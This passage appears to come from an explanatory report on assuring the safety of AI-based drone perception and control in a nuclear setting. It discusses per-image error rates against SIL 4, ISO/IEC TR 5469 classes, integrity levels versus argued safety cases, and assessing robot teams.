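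The error rate for a single image can differ greatly from the rate at which a drone fails to brake in time. A drone that takes 20 images during a two-second approach to a pipe may need to recognise the pipe in only one of the first five to brake in time. If one image in 10 is wrong and the errors are independent, the drone misses the pipe in all five only once in 100,000 approaches. But dust on the lens can spoil all five at once, so the true figure could be close to the error rate for a single image. Even meeting the SIL 4 number would not show that the software complies with the standard, which applies its probabilities to random hardware faults and treats every software fault as a systematic error that developers have to prevent by good methods.

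Adelard also rejects fixed levels for how hard AI is to assure, because the difficulty depends on how well people can understand and test the particular model, and because research may soon make a hard problem easier. It does, however, use low, medium and high levels for risk. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) goes further and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class as they are and the second with extra measures, but there is no known way for them to cover the third.

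Engineers can combine the two approaches by using integrity levels to determine how much evidence a function needs and an argument to explain why that evidence is enough. The braking monitors in the hall are conventional software, so engineers could give them an integrity level and use the existing tables. In the assurance case, they would then argue that the monitors react in time and work in dust, and that the policies don't trigger them too often.

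An argued safety case needs reviewers who can judge it, but ONR notes that the nuclear sector currently has limited knowledge for assessing AI from contractors. Reviewers could therefore miss the flaws in a weak argument and accept it. Fixed levels would help them, but the usual tables apply to one safety function at a time. A manufacturer could complete every listed measure for the network in each of three drones, and the drones could still collide. A table for robot teams would need measures for the whole team, such as an analysis of the closed loop with all the policies running together.
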